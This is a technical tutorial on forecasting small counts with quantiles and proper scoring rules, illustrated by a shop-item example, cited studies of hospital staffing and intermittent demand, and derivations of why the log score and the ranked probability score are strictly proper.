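The normal approximation to a quantile is the mean plus z standard deviations, where z is the standard normal quantile at the chosen level, for example 1.28 at 0.9. *Standardization of laparoscopic trays using an inventory optimization model*, a study at a large academic hospital, used this formula to decide how many trays of surgical instruments to keep. The formula is accurate when the normal distribution fits the counts well. For a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, it gives a 0.9 quantile of 25.7, which rounds to the correct 26.

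For the shop item, the formula gives 0.76 + 1.28 × 1.04 = 2.09. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right answer, 2, while rounding up gives 3. At level 0.95 the formula gives 2.47, which must be rounded up to get the right answer, 3, so no single rounding convention works at both levels.

The mean and variance don't determine a quantile. We can compare the shop item with two others. Customers buy the second item one or three at a time. The third usually sells one unit or none, but occasionally a customer buys five.

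| Item | Probabilities | 0.9 quantile | Average cost of 2 units | Lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop item | 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 for 0 to 4 | 2 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Singly or in threes | 0.54 for 0, 0.31 for 1, 0.15 for 3 | 3 | 2.74 | 2.24 |
| Occasional five | 0.42 for 0, 0.535 for 1, 0.045 for 5 | 1 | 2.59 | 2.04 |

All three distributions have a mean of 0.76 and a variance of 1.08, so any rule based only on those two numbers leads to the same stock for each. With costs of 9 and 1, preparing 2 units is the best choice for the first distribution but costs over 20% more than the best choice for each of the others. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves a much stronger result by constructing two demand distributions that have the same moments (the family of averages that includes the mean and variance) but require incompatible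 orders.

A planner who has only a mean and a variance can still use the formula as a rough guide, but there is no reason to use it when a predictive distribution is available, since reading off the quantile is easier.

### Which costs lead to a quantile

The newsvendor rule assumes that every missing unit costs the same and so does every surplus unit. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, asks how far this assumption can be relaxed. The answer is a family of losses that Gneiting calls generalized piecewise linear. For a forecast x and an outcome y they have the form

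L(x, y) = τ × (g(y) − g(x)) if x ≤ y

L(x, y) = (1 − τ) × (g(x) − g(y)) if x ≥ y

where g is any function that never decreases. Taking g(x) = x gives ordinary quantile loss. If a loss has this form, the quantile at level τ is the best point forecast. The converse also holds under mild conditions: if the quantile at level τ is the best forecast whatever the predictive distribution, the loss must have this form. Gneiting builds on earlier proofs by Thomson, Saerens and Komunjer. For the quantile to be the only best forecast, g must also rise everywhere, as *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) sets out.

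The function g converts the outcome into whatever the decision-maker values. Gneiting's example, in the talk *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, is a wind farm whose power output grows with the cube of the wind speed up to a limit, then stays constant. If the operator predicts too little wind, the farm can sell its surplus energy only at a loss. If the operator predicts too much, the farm must buy the missing energy on the spot market. Both losses are proportional to the error in power, not in wind speed, but the best forecast of wind speed is still a quantile, at the level set by the two prices. The mean does not convert in the same way, since the cube of the mean speed is not the mean of the cubed speed.

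With whole numbers, the same unit-by-unit reasoning shows why g makes no difference. Preparing the kth unit saves τd if demand reaches k and wastes (1 − τ)d if it doesn't, where d is the step g(k) − g(k − 1). The factor d appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. The shop should still prepare 2 whether the second unit matters half as much as the first or ten times as much.

The comparison fails if the cost of a missing unit depends on how many others are missing. Suppose a surplus unit still costs 1, but a shortage costs 9 times its square, so one missing unit costs 9 and two cost 36. The best number rises from 2 to 3, where the average cost is 2.54, against 2.88 at 2. A flat penalty lowers the best number instead. If the shop loses 5 on any day it runs short, however many customers it turns away, the best number is 1, whereas it would be 2 if each missing unit cost 5.

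In these cases the best choice is still a quantile of this particular distribution, as any whole number from 0 to 4 is, but no fixed level gives the right answer for every distribution. The planner has to work out the cost of each option from the full set of probabilities, as in the tables above. (A fixed threshold or a budget shared between items also takes more than this rule.)

### Nurses in an emergency room

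Rudin and Vahn (2013), in *The Big Data Newsvendor*, applied the rule to nurse staffing in the emergency room of a large British teaching hospital, which must keep a set ratio of nurses to patients. If more patients arrive than expected, the hospital calls in agency nurses, and if fewer arrive, its regular nurses sit idle. Rudin and Vahn assumed that an agency nurse costs 2.5 times as much per hour as a regular one, so they set the shortage cost at 2.5 and the surplus cost at 1, which gives a quantile level of 2.5/(2.5 + 1), or about 0.71.

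That level looks too high. A hospital that is one nurse short pays the agency 2.5 but saves the 1 it would have paid a regular nurse, so the shortage costs 1.5 and the level should be 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Similarly, a missed sale costs the shop 9, not 10, because the shop saves the cost of making the unit. Whether the correction changes the decision depends on the distribution, and with the shop forecast both levels give a quantile of 1.

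The data were patient numbers every two hours from July 2008 to June 2009. Rudin and Vahn compared two ways of forecasting the 0.71 quantile three periods ahead. The baseline was the in-sample quantile, which is the quantile of the past values alone. The alternative was quantile regression, which fits a formula by minimizing quantile loss on past data. Its inputs were the day of the week, the time of day and patient numbers from up to 24 previous days. They fitted both methods on 1,344 periods and tested them on another 672.

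| Previous days included | Average cost compared with the in-sample quantile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 6 | 91% |
| 12 | 85% |
| 18 | 78% |
| 22 | 77% |
| 24 | 77% |

The improvement with no previous days was not statistically significant. The 23% saving is the best of 13 versions on the same test data, which overstates it, though probably only slightly, since every version with 18 or more days saved at least 22%. Both methods targeted the same level, so the saving measures the value of better information about demand, not how much the hospital would gain by switching from a mean to a quantile.

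Other hospital decisions call for low quantile levels. *The Timing of Staffing Decisions in Hospital Operating Rooms* describes a regular wage for scheduled hours and an overtime rate for hours beyond them. If overtime pays time and a half, an hour of shortage costs an extra half of the regular hourly wage and an idle hour costs the full wage, so the level is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. On wages alone, the hospital should schedule few enough hours that it needs overtime on most days.

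Running the rule backwards gives an estimate of the costs behind a decision. *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model* applied this to a hospital that reserves operating-room time for heart surgery, and found that the hospital gave more weight to idle capacity than to overruns and long working hours for staff. With small counts, the method gives only a range for the cost ratio. A shop that always prepares 3 units of the example item is acting as if a missed sale cost between 11.5 and 32 times as much as an unsold unit.

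## How does quantile loss behave when the outcome is a whole number?

Quantile loss measures the cost of a stocking decision, and evaluators can also use it to compare forecasters by averaging each forecaster's loss over many days. With small counts, the outcomes and quantiles are whole numbers, so some wrong forecasts score exactly as well as the right one.

### Straight lines with corners

Suppose the item sells 2 units one day, and we plot the loss at level 0.8 against every possible forecast. The plot is a V with its lowest point at 2. It falls by 0.8 for each unit that the forecast rises towards 2, and climbs by 0.2 for each unit beyond. The expected loss is an average of five such Vs, one for each count from 0 to 4, weighted by the probabilities in the shop forecast. Each V bends only at a whole number, so the average bends only at whole numbers too:

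```
Expected loss at level 0.8

0.65 |                                 *
0.60 | *                             *
0.55 |   *                         *
0.50 |     *                   * *
0.45 |                       *
0.40 |       *           * *
0.35 |         * * * * *
     +-----------------------------------
       0       1       2       3       4
                   forecast
```

Between the whole numbers k and k + 1, the slope is F(k) − τ. At level 0.8 the slopes are therefore 0.55 − 0.8 = −0.25, then 0, 0.12 and 0.17. The same rule gives the expected losses at other levels:

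| Forecast | Level 0.5 | Level 0.8 | Level 0.9 | Level 0.95 | Level 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.380 | 0.608 | 0.684 | 0.722 | 0.752 |
| 1 | 0.430 | 0.358 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.312 |
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.358 | 0.234 | 0.172 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 1.150 | 0.478 | 0.254 | 0.142 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 1.620 | 0.648 | 0.324 | 0.162 | 0.032 |

A fractional forecast never has a lower expected loss than both neighbouring whole numbers, because its expected loss lies on the straight line between theirs. At level 0.9, for example, the expected loss is 0.334 for a forecast of 1, 0.234 for 2, and 0.284, the average of the two, for 1.5. Rounding can therefore help, but rounding to the wrong whole number is worse than leaving the fraction alone. Forecasting the mean, 0.76, at the same level gives an expected loss of 0.418. Rounding up to 1 lowers it to 0.334, and rounding down to 0 raises it to 0.684.

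### Ties

The plot is flat between 1 and 2 at level 0.8 because the probability of selling 1 or fewer is exactly 0.80. The quantile is 1, the smallest count that reaches the level, but a forecast of 2, or 1.37, has the same expected loss of 0.358. Quantile loss is therefore consistent here, since no forecast has a lower expected loss than the quantile, but not strictly consistent, since other forecasts match it.

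*Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (2011) proves that the best forecasts under quantile loss are always all the numbers in the interval of quantiles at the chosen level. Different forecasts can tie for best only if the distribution has a gap, and count distributions have one between every pair of neighbouring values.

Papers can appear to disagree about when quantile loss is strictly consistent because they define the quantile differently. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) calls the loss strictly consistent for every distribution with a finite mean, while *The Efficiency Gap* (2020) restricts the claim to distributions whose quantile is unique. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that the loss is strictly consistent even without a unique quantile if we let the quantile be a set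 of numbers. In the example, the set is everything from 1 to 2, and every forecast outside it has a higher expected loss.

Exact ties are unusual for a fitted distribution but common with in-sample quantiles. In a record of 20 days, the share of days with 1 sale or fewer is always a multiple of 0.05, so it can easily equal 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95.

Near ties are more common, and they make forecasters hard to tell apart. At level 0.82 the correct forecast is 2, and its expected loss is only 0.02 lower than that of 1. On any given day, submitting 2 instead of 1 raises the loss by 0.18 if the item sells 1 or fewer and lowers it by 0.82 if it sells more. It would take about 1,600 days, more than four years, for the expected gain to reach two standard errors.

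The same arithmetic makes some errors harmless. If the true probability of 1 or fewer is 0.80 and a forecaster estimates it as 0.79, they will submit 2 instead of 1 at level 0.8, but their expected loss will be the same. Small estimation errors change the quantile of a count only when F(k) is close to τ, and there the extra unit barely changes the expected loss.

### Different forecasts, same score

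At level 0.9, the shop forecast and the Poisson rival both give a quantile of 2, so they receive the same loss however many units sell. But the rival gives 3 or more sales a probability of 0.042, compared with 0.08 for the shop forecast, and it gives 4 or more only a quarter of the shop forecast's probability. These differences never show up in the loss at level 0.9, however long the record.

A different level can separate them. If the shop forecast is right, the expected losses are:

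| Level | Shop forecast says | Its loss | Poisson rival says | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.380 | 1 | 0.430 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.234 | 2 | 0.234 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.142 | 2 | 0.172 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.032 | 3 | 0.052 |

At 0.95 the rival's loss is 21% higher, and at 0.99 it is 62% higher. But the two forecasts give different quantiles at only 17% of levels between 0 and 1, so an evaluator who picked one level at random would usually find no difference in loss.

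Continuous outcomes seldom cause this problem, because two different distributions of temperature, for example, nearly always have slightly different 0.9 quantiles. With small counts, many distributions share the same quantile. Every Poisson distribution with a mean between 0.54 and 1.10 has a 0.9 quantile of 2, so two forecasters could get identical scores at that level even if one expects twice the sales. Even a forecaster who says "certainly 2" gets the same score at level 0.9 as the honest shop forecast.

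This does no harm to a shop with a cost ratio of 9 to 1, but a good score at level 0.9 can badly mislead anyone who takes it as evidence that the forecaster predicted the tail correctly.

### Levels below the share of zeros

At low levels, almost every forecast of a slow-selling item is 0, because a quantile is 0 at every level up to the probability of no sales. At level 0.1, any forecaster who gives zero sales a probability of at least 0.1 will submit 0, and the day's loss is a tenth of the number sold. The average loss settles at 0.076, a tenth of the item's mean sales, whether the forecaster gives zero sales a probability of 0.15 or 0.95.

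This is why *Intermittent time series forecasting* scores no quantile level below 0.5. *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (Damato, Azzimonti and Corani, 2025) also scores none below 0.5 in its test of six methods on about 40,000 series with many zeros. *fable.intermittent* drops the levels from 0.005 to 0.25.

Starting at 0.5 is not always high enough. One of the datasets used by Damato and colleagues contains 5,000 monthly series of demand for Royal Air Force spare parts, and in the median series 90% of months have no demand. They divided each method's quantile loss by the loss that in-sample quantiles achieve on the training data. Five of the six methods had these average results:

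| Level | Lowest of the five | Highest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| 0.99 | 2.09 | 3.72 |

The five methods score almost the same at the 0.5 and 0.8 quantile levels, presumably because they all forecast zero for most parts. Their scores differ noticeably only once the level reaches about 0.9, the typical share of zeros. A sensible rule would be to compare each level with the series' own share of zeros, not with 0.5.

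Low levels still have some use, because the loss there penalizes a forecaster who predicts demand where zero is correct. The sixth method, which adds error margins to a point forecast, had a scaled loss of 1.37 at level 0.5 and 1.22 at 0.8.

### Interpolation and rounding

Many count forecasts are fractions because of the software that produces them. Suppose an item's sales over ten days, in order of size, were 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. Nine of the ten days had 2 sales or fewer, so the in-sample 0.9 quantile is 2. The default quantile functions in R and in Python's NumPy interpolate between neighbouring observations and return 2.2. At level 0.95 they return 3.1, although the smallest count that covers at least 95% of the days is 4.

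Interpolating a quantile instead of submitting a whole number often changes the score only slightly. If the shop forecast is right, submitting 2.2 instead of 2 at level 0.9 raises the expected loss from 0.234 to 0.238. But an evaluator who compares one method's interpolated quantiles with another's whole numbers is partly comparing software defaults, which can decide the ranking when the methods are nearly tied.

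Models that treat a count as a continuous quantity also produce fractions, and the right way to round them depends on the model. What matters is which stretch of the continuous scale stands for each count:

| Stretch that stands for the count 2 | Correct rounding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1, up to 2 | Up | Continuous version of the Poisson distribution |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | To the nearest | Normal distribution, reading everything below 0.5 as 0 |
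| 2 to 3 | Down | Count plus random noise between 0 and 1 |

The continuous Poisson distribution in the first row comes from Padellini and Rue (2018), in *Model-aware Quantile Regression for Discrete Data*, who build on earlier work by Ilienko. Its cumulative function is

F(x) = Γ(x + 1, λ) / Γ(x + 1), for x above −1

where Γ(x + 1, λ) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of e^(−s) s^x from λ upwards. At whole numbers F agrees exactly with the ordinary Poisson distribution, and in between it fills the flat steps of the staircase with a smooth curve. Padellini and Rue prove that rounding a continuous Poisson variable up gives an ordinary Poisson variable, and the same holds for the quantiles. For the Poisson rival, the continuous 0.9 quantile is about 1.4. Rounding up gives the correct 2, while rounding to the nearest whole number gives 1.

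### The experiments of Homburg and colleagues

Rounding can't fix a continuous model with the wrong shape. Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes*, measured how much accuracy forecasters lose when they fit a normal model to counts and round the result. They worked with artificial processes, so they could calculate the true predictive distribution and its quantiles.

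In their baseline process, each unit present in one period stays for the next with probability α, as patients on a hospital ward might, and a Poisson number of new units arrives. The higher α is, the more strongly each count depends on the previous one. The competing normal model had the same mean, variance and autocorrelation (the correlation between one period and the next), and the researchers rounded its forecasts up.

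For the median, the comparison used average absolute error. When α was 0.8 and the mean count was between 1 and 5, the normal model's error was 1.5 to 3 times that of the true median. The gap narrowed as the mean rose but was still noticeable at a mean of 10.

An example of our own shows how the ratio gets so large. Suppose the mean is 2.3, α is 0.8 and yesterday's count was 2. Today's expected count is 0.8 × 2 + 0.46 = 2.06, which is also the normal model's median. Rounding up gives a forecast of 3, but the true median is 2. The expected absolute error is 0.59 for a forecast of 2 and 1.07 for a forecast of 3, a ratio of 1.8. Rounding to the nearest number would have given the correct median here, although earlier work by Homburg found that the two ways of rounding gave similar results for medians overall, and that rounding up was better for upper quantiles.

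For upper quantiles, Homburg and colleagues used the average amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, counting days without an excess as zero. At level 0.95, the normal forecast was usually too high, and the average excess was generally less than half its value under the true quantile. At 0.99 and 0.995, the normal forecast was more often too low because the true distribution has a heavier upper tail, and overdispersion made this worse.

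The average excess, meaning the average amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, exaggerates errors when counts are small. It is also not consistent for a quantile, because an absurdly high forecast would have no excess. For the shop item at level 0.9, the normal approximation gives 2.09, which rounds up to 3, while the correct forecast is 2. The average excess is 0.03 units for the forecast of 3 and 0.11 for the forecast of 2, a ratio of 0.27. The quantile loss is only 9% higher for the forecast of 3 (0.254 against 0.234).

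Real forecasters also have to estimate their models. In a further experiment the team simulated 1,000 series for each setting, this time with trend and seasonality, and fitted both a count model and a normal regression model. The ranges below cover nine combinations of trend and seasonality, with 250 observations in each series and a low baseline count:

| | Count model | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
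| Forecast equals the true median | 80–94% of series | 27–41% of series |
| Extra absolute error | 0.2–1.0% | 10–20% |
| Forecast equals the true 0.95 quantile | 68–85% of series | 29–77% of series |
| Average excess, relative to the true quantile | 0.90–1.35 | 0.85–1.28 |

The last row does not favour either model, because forecasts that are too high in some series offset forecasts that are too low in others. The share of exact matches is clearer evidence, and the count model did better on that measure in every combination.

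Homburg and colleagues strongly discourage rounding forecasts from a normal distribution. For means up to 10, they recommend a count model for upper quantiles in every case, and for medians unless autocorrelation is low. The advice seems sound, but their results probably overstate the count model's advantage because the fitted model always belonged to the same family as the process that generated the data, which can't be ensured with real sales.

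According to the study, in-sample quantiles can also be poor forecasts when counts depend on one another. With a mean of 5 and α = 0.8, the 0.95 quantile of a long record is 9, but the correct forecast of that quantile is 5 if the last count was 3, 7 if it was 5, and 8 if it was 6.

### Fitting a quantile model to counts

The corners and ties described above cause problems for quantile regression, which the nurse-staffing study in the previous section used, when counts are small. As the price falls, for example, the true quantile jumps from one whole number to the next, while a regression formula changes smoothly. The usual methods for calculating standard errors also fail, because they require a smooth distribution.

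Machado and Santos Silva (2005), in *Quantiles for counts*, showed that standard quantile regression works again once the data have been smoothed artificially. Their method, known as jittering, has four steps:

1. Add a random number between 0 and 1 to each count, so that a day with 2 sales might become 2.37. Call the result Z.
2. Fit the formula Q(τ) = τ + exp(b₀ + b₁ × price + …) for the quantile of Z. The τ is there because an item that never sells has a Z spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose quantile is τ.
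3. Subtract 1 from the fitted quantile and round up to get the count.
4. Repeat with fresh random numbers and average the coefficients, so that the result does not depend on one draw. *Bayesian Quantile Regression for Longitudinal Count Data* (2022) describes this step as a way to allow for the variation that the noise adds.

For the shop item at level 0.9, the quantile of Z is 2.83. Subtracting 1 and rounding up gives 2, the correct quantile. At level 0.8, the quantile of Z is exactly 2 and the same calculation gives 1, so the noise also removes the tie.

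However, the noise matters most when counts are small. Software fits the formula using log(Z − τ). At the median, where τ = 0.5, two days with no sales and noise of 0.51 and 0.95 become −4.6 and −0.8. Days with 1 and 4 sales, both with noise of 0.5, become 0 and 1.4. The two days with no sales therefore end up further apart than the days with 1 and 4 sales. *Bayesian density regression for count data* (2014) warns that this leads to poor estimates when counts are low.

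Fitting each level separately can also make the quantiles cross, so that the 0.9 quantile comes out as 3 and the 0.95 quantile as 2. No distribution has such quantiles. Swapping the two numbers lowers the sum of the two losses by (0.95 − 0.90) × (3 − 2) = 0.05 every day, however many units sell.

Padellini and Rue avoid the noise that jittering adds by assuming that the counts follow a Poisson, binomial or negative binomial distribution and fitting the quantile of its continuous version. Because the same distribution underlies every quantile level, crossing is less of a problem. In a comparison with jittering on 300 simulated Poisson datasets, their method handled crossing well even in small samples. However, the quality of its estimates depends on how well the assumed distribution fits the counts.

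*Flexible Bayesian Quantile Regression for Counts via Generative Modeling* (Yamauchi, Kobayashi and Sugasawa, 2024) drops that assumption. It treats each count as a hidden continuous value rounded up, so a hidden value between 1 and 2 appears as 2. It models the hidden value and the predictors jointly as a mixture of normal distributions cut off at −1, and estimates the number of components from the data. The method then calculates the quantile of the hidden value for each observation, fits smooth curves to these quantiles, and rounds up. Because the method is Bayesian, it produces many plausible versions of each curve, which show how uncertain the estimate is.

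They tested it on simulated data in six settings, with 1,000 observations and one predictor in each. The table shows the squared error of the estimated 0.9 quantile, added up over the range of the predictor:

| How the data were generated | New method | Continuous Poisson method | Jittering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Mixture of Poisson and binomial | 4.3 | 194.0 | 17.2 |
| Mixture of rounded normals | 3.4 | 43.0 | 38.2 |
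| Poisson with extra zeros | 2.2 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Poisson and binomial mixture with extra zeros | 17.5 | 205.9 | 22.1 |
| Rounded normals with extra zeros | 5.6 | 42.1 | 44.9 |

The continuous Poisson method (with an allowance for extra zeros in the last three rows) beat the other methods by a wide margin when its assumption was true but performed badly otherwise. Over the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the new method had the lowest error in 11 of the 18 comparisons. Jittering had the lowest error in two, both at the median, and its estimated quantiles crossed in the last setting.

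Low quantile levels were a problem here too, because the competing method could not calculate a smooth quantile for many observations. If a model treats some share of the zeros as certain, no such quantile exists below that share.

Yamauchi and colleagues also predicted how many days 498 heart-attack patients would stay in hospital. Over 20 random splits into training and test data, their method usually scored better than the continuous Poisson method on a weighted average of quantile losses at levels 0.1 to 0.9. This is weak evidence about an item like the shop's, because hospital stays run to many days and the only competitor was a Poisson model. A negative binomial distribution fitted directly would have been a harder test for counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its quantiles are whole numbers that never cross.

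## Which scores for a full distribution are proper, and how do they differ?

Quantile loss at level 0.9 can't distinguish the shop forecast from the Poisson rival, because both give a quantile of 2. Comparing whole predictive distributions requires a score that depends on all the probabilities. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed several such scores for counts, along with checks of calibration, and applied them to patent data and to larynx cancer cases in Germany. Several R packages now compute these scores.

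### Seven scores on one example

In the table, p and F are the forecast's probability and cumulative distribution functions, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and y is the number of units sold. The formulas follow *Predictive Model Assessment with Proper Scoring Rules*, a manual page for the R count-series package tscount, but tscount omits the 1 in the quadratic score. The last two columns give each forecast's expected score if the shop forecast is right.

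| Score | Formula | Status | Shop forecast | Poisson rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −log p(y) | Strictly proper | 1.185 | 1.237 |
| Quadratic (Brier) | 1 − 2p(y) + Σ p(k)² | Strictly proper | 0.617 | 0.636 |
| Spherical | −p(y) / √(Σ p(k)²) | Strictly proper | −0.619 | −0.603 |
| Ranked probability (RPS) | Σ (F(k) − [y ≤ k])² | Strictly proper | 0.510 | 0.519 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | ((y − μ)/σ)² + 2 log σ | Proper, not strictly | 1.079 | 1.150 |
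| Squared error of the mean | (y − μ)² | Proper, not strictly | 1.082 | 1.082 |
| Normalized squared error | ((y − μ)/σ)² | Not proper | 1.000 | 1.424 |

(The bracket [y ≤ k] is 1 if y is at most k and 0 otherwise.)

Under the log score, the shop forecast's penalty is −log 0.55 = 0.60 on a day with no sales and −log 0.03 = 3.51 on a day with 4 sales.

The quadratic and spherical scores compare the forecast's list of probabilities with a list that has 1 at the observed count and 0 everywhere else. The quadratic score is the squared distance between the two lists, and the spherical score is minus the cosine of the angle between them.

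The RPS applies the same idea to cumulative probabilities. If the shop sells 2 units, the cumulative probabilities for 0 and 1 should ideally have been 0, and those from 2 upwards should have been 1, so the score is

0.55² + 0.80² + (1 − 0.92)² + (1 − 0.97)² = 0.950

Brehmer and colleagues also give it in a form that is easier to interpret:

RPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The RPS is therefore in units of sales. On a day without sales, the shop forecast gets 0.76 − 0.51 = 0.25. As Gneiting and Raftery point out, the score of a forecast with no spread is simply its absolute error, so point forecasts and distributions can compete on one scale. "Certainly 0", which did so well under absolute error, has an expected RPS of 0.76 against 0.510 for the honest distribution. (The RPS is also twice the quantile loss averaged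 over all levels.) Some papers, such as Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, call it the discrete ranked probability score.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score depends on the forecast only through its mean and variance. If a forecaster believes the shop forecast and reports mean m and variance v, the expected score is

(1.08 + (m − 0.76)²) / v + log v

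which is lowest at m = 0.76 and v = 1.08, so honesty pays. But the item that customers buy singly or in threes has the same mean and variance, so a forecaster who confused the two items would lose nothing under this score, despite calling a sale of exactly 2 units impossible. The score is useful when a forecaster has published only a mean and a variance.

The normalized squared error is useful only as a diagnostic. It averages 1 if the forecast's mean and variance are right, so the rival's 1.42 shows that the variance of sales is 42% higher than a Poisson distribution allows. It is not a proper score, because a forecaster can lower it by overstating the variance. For example, multiplying the shop forecast's variance by ten lowers the expected value from 1 to 0.1.

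*Weighted-Average Least Squares for Negative Binomial Regression* (2024) compares count models only by the log, quadratic and spherical scores, arguing that only strictly proper scores address both calibration and sharpness. Using only strictly proper scores seems a good default for anyone who has the full distribution.

### Why the log score is strictly proper

Suppose a forecaster believes q and reports p. The expected loss from reporting p, minus the expected loss from reporting q, is

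Σ q(k) log(q(k) / p(k))

Statisticians call this quantity the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. To prove the score proper, we need to show that it is never negative. For any positive x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p(k)/q(k) and summing over the counts that the forecaster thinks possible gives

Σ q(k) log(p(k) / q(k)) ≤ Σ q(k) (p(k)/q(k) − 1) = Σ p(k) − 1 ≤ 0

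The left side is minus the relative entropy, so the relative entropy is at least 0. It equals 0 only if p(k) = q(k) for every count, so reporting any distribution other than the one the forecaster believes gives a higher expected loss.

The relative entropy of the shop forecast with respect to the Poisson rival is 0.052, the gap between their log scores in the table. If the shop forecast is right, it typically gives each day's sales e^0.052, or about 1.05, times the probability the rival gives. Over 100 days these factors multiply to about 180.

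### Why the RPS is strictly proper

The RPS adds up quadratic scores for a series of yes/no events: 0 or fewer, 1 or fewer, 2 or fewer, and so on. Take one of these events, and suppose that the forecaster believes its probability is f but reports x. The expected loss is

f(1 − x)² + (1 − f)x² = f(1 − f) + (x − f)²

The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is lowest at x = f. Summing over all the events gives

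expected RPS = Σ F(k)(1 − F(k)) + Σ (P(k) − F(k))²

where F is what the forecaster believes and P is the report. An honest report makes every term of the second sum zero, and no other report does, because two distributions with the same cumulative probabilities are the same distribution. (The forecast needs a finite mean, or the sums may be infinite.) For the shop forecast the first sum is 0.5102. The rival adds 0.0093.

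Replacing the quadratic score with the log score in this construction gives the ranked log score, which is strictly proper for the same reason. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the Python library scoringrules, describes this score.

There are infinitely many other proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery prove that every proper score, apart from some irregular ones, comes from a convex function. For a yes/no event, the function is a convex curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, and the score depends on the curve's tangent at the reported probability. The forecaster scores the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't, with higher scores being better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q therefore expects a score equal to the tangent's height at q. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so this height is greatest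 when the tangent touches the curve at q, which happens when the forecaster honestly reports q. A parabola produces the quadratic score, and the curve x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x) produces the log score.

### Which days decide the comparison

Both scores rank the shop forecast above the Poisson rival, but for different reasons. For each outcome, the table shows how much higher the rival's loss is on a day with that outcome, and how much this difference contributes to the long-run average.

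| Units sold | Share of days | Log score, one day | Log score, contribution | RPS, one day | RPS, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | +0.162 | +0.0892 | +0.067 | +0.0367 |
| 1 | 25% | −0.352 | −0.0880 | −0.098 | −0.0245 |
| 2 | 12% | −0.118 | −0.0142 | −0.052 | −0.0062 |
| 3 | 5% | +0.379 | +0.0190 | +0.025 | +0.0012 |
| 4 | 3% | +1.529 | +0.0459 | +0.069 | +0.0021 |
| Total | | | +0.0519 | | +0.0093 |

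Under the log score, the rival's losses on days with no sales and its gains on days with one sale almost cancel. Nearly 90% of the gap comes from the 3% of days with 4 sales, an outcome the rival gave a probability of only 0.0065. On the remaining days, the two forecasts score almost the same.

Under the RPS, days with 4 sales contribute less than a quarter of the gap. When the gap is split by event instead of by outcome, nearly three quarters of it comes from "no sales", to which the rival gives a probability of 0.468 instead of 0.55.

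The RPS gap is smaller, but it varies less from day to day. If the shop forecast is right, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 180 days under the log score and 245 days under the RPS. Both are far fewer than the 1,600 days quantile loss at level 0.82 would take to separate forecasts of 1 and 2.

### Probability or distance?

The main dispute about these scores concerns near misses. Suppose the shop sells 3 units, and two forecasters each gave that outcome a probability of 0.05. The first put the other 0.95 on 2 units, and the second put it on 0. They get the same log score, 3.00, and the same quadratic score, but the first has an RPS of 0.90 and the second has an RPS of 2.71.

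The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability assigned to what happened, while the RPS is sensitive to distance. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Bernardo also proved that, under regularity conditions, the log score is the only proper local score, apart from rescaling and adding terms that depend only on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery call his argument for locality "subject to debate" and note that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite.

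*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues for locality, pointing out that log scores can be interpreted directly in terms of probabilities or bits of information and don't change when the scale is transformed. The RPS depends on the scale. Scoring log(1 + sales) instead of sales, for example, gives the event "no sales" three times the weight of the event "3 or fewer".

Its more serious complaint is that the RPS favours outcomes near the forecast's median, however little probability the forecast gave them. Small counts show this clearly:

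- The Poisson rival has a median of 1 and gives zero sales a higher probability than one sale (0.468 against 0.355). Yet its RPS is better on a day with one sale (0.25) than on a day with none (0.32).
- The forecast for the item that customers buy singly or in threes gives 3 units a probability of 0.15 and 2 units a probability of 0. Its RPS is 1.74 if 3 units sell and 1.04 if 2 units sell. The log score for the "impossible" 2 units is infinite.

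The RPS remains proper despite the second case, so the forecaster gains nothing on average by misreporting. The complaint matters more when someone judges a forecast on one or two outcomes, which is a poor way to use any score.

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against using the RPS for match results, although earlier authors had recommended distance-sensitive scores for that purpose. Distance may not mean much when the only outcomes are a home win, a draw and an away win, but it usually does with counts. A shop that could have sold 3 units lost one sale if it stocked 2 and three sales if it stocked none. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) makes a similar point about software that grades disease severity in medical images, where shuffling the order of the grades would not change the log and quadratic scores.

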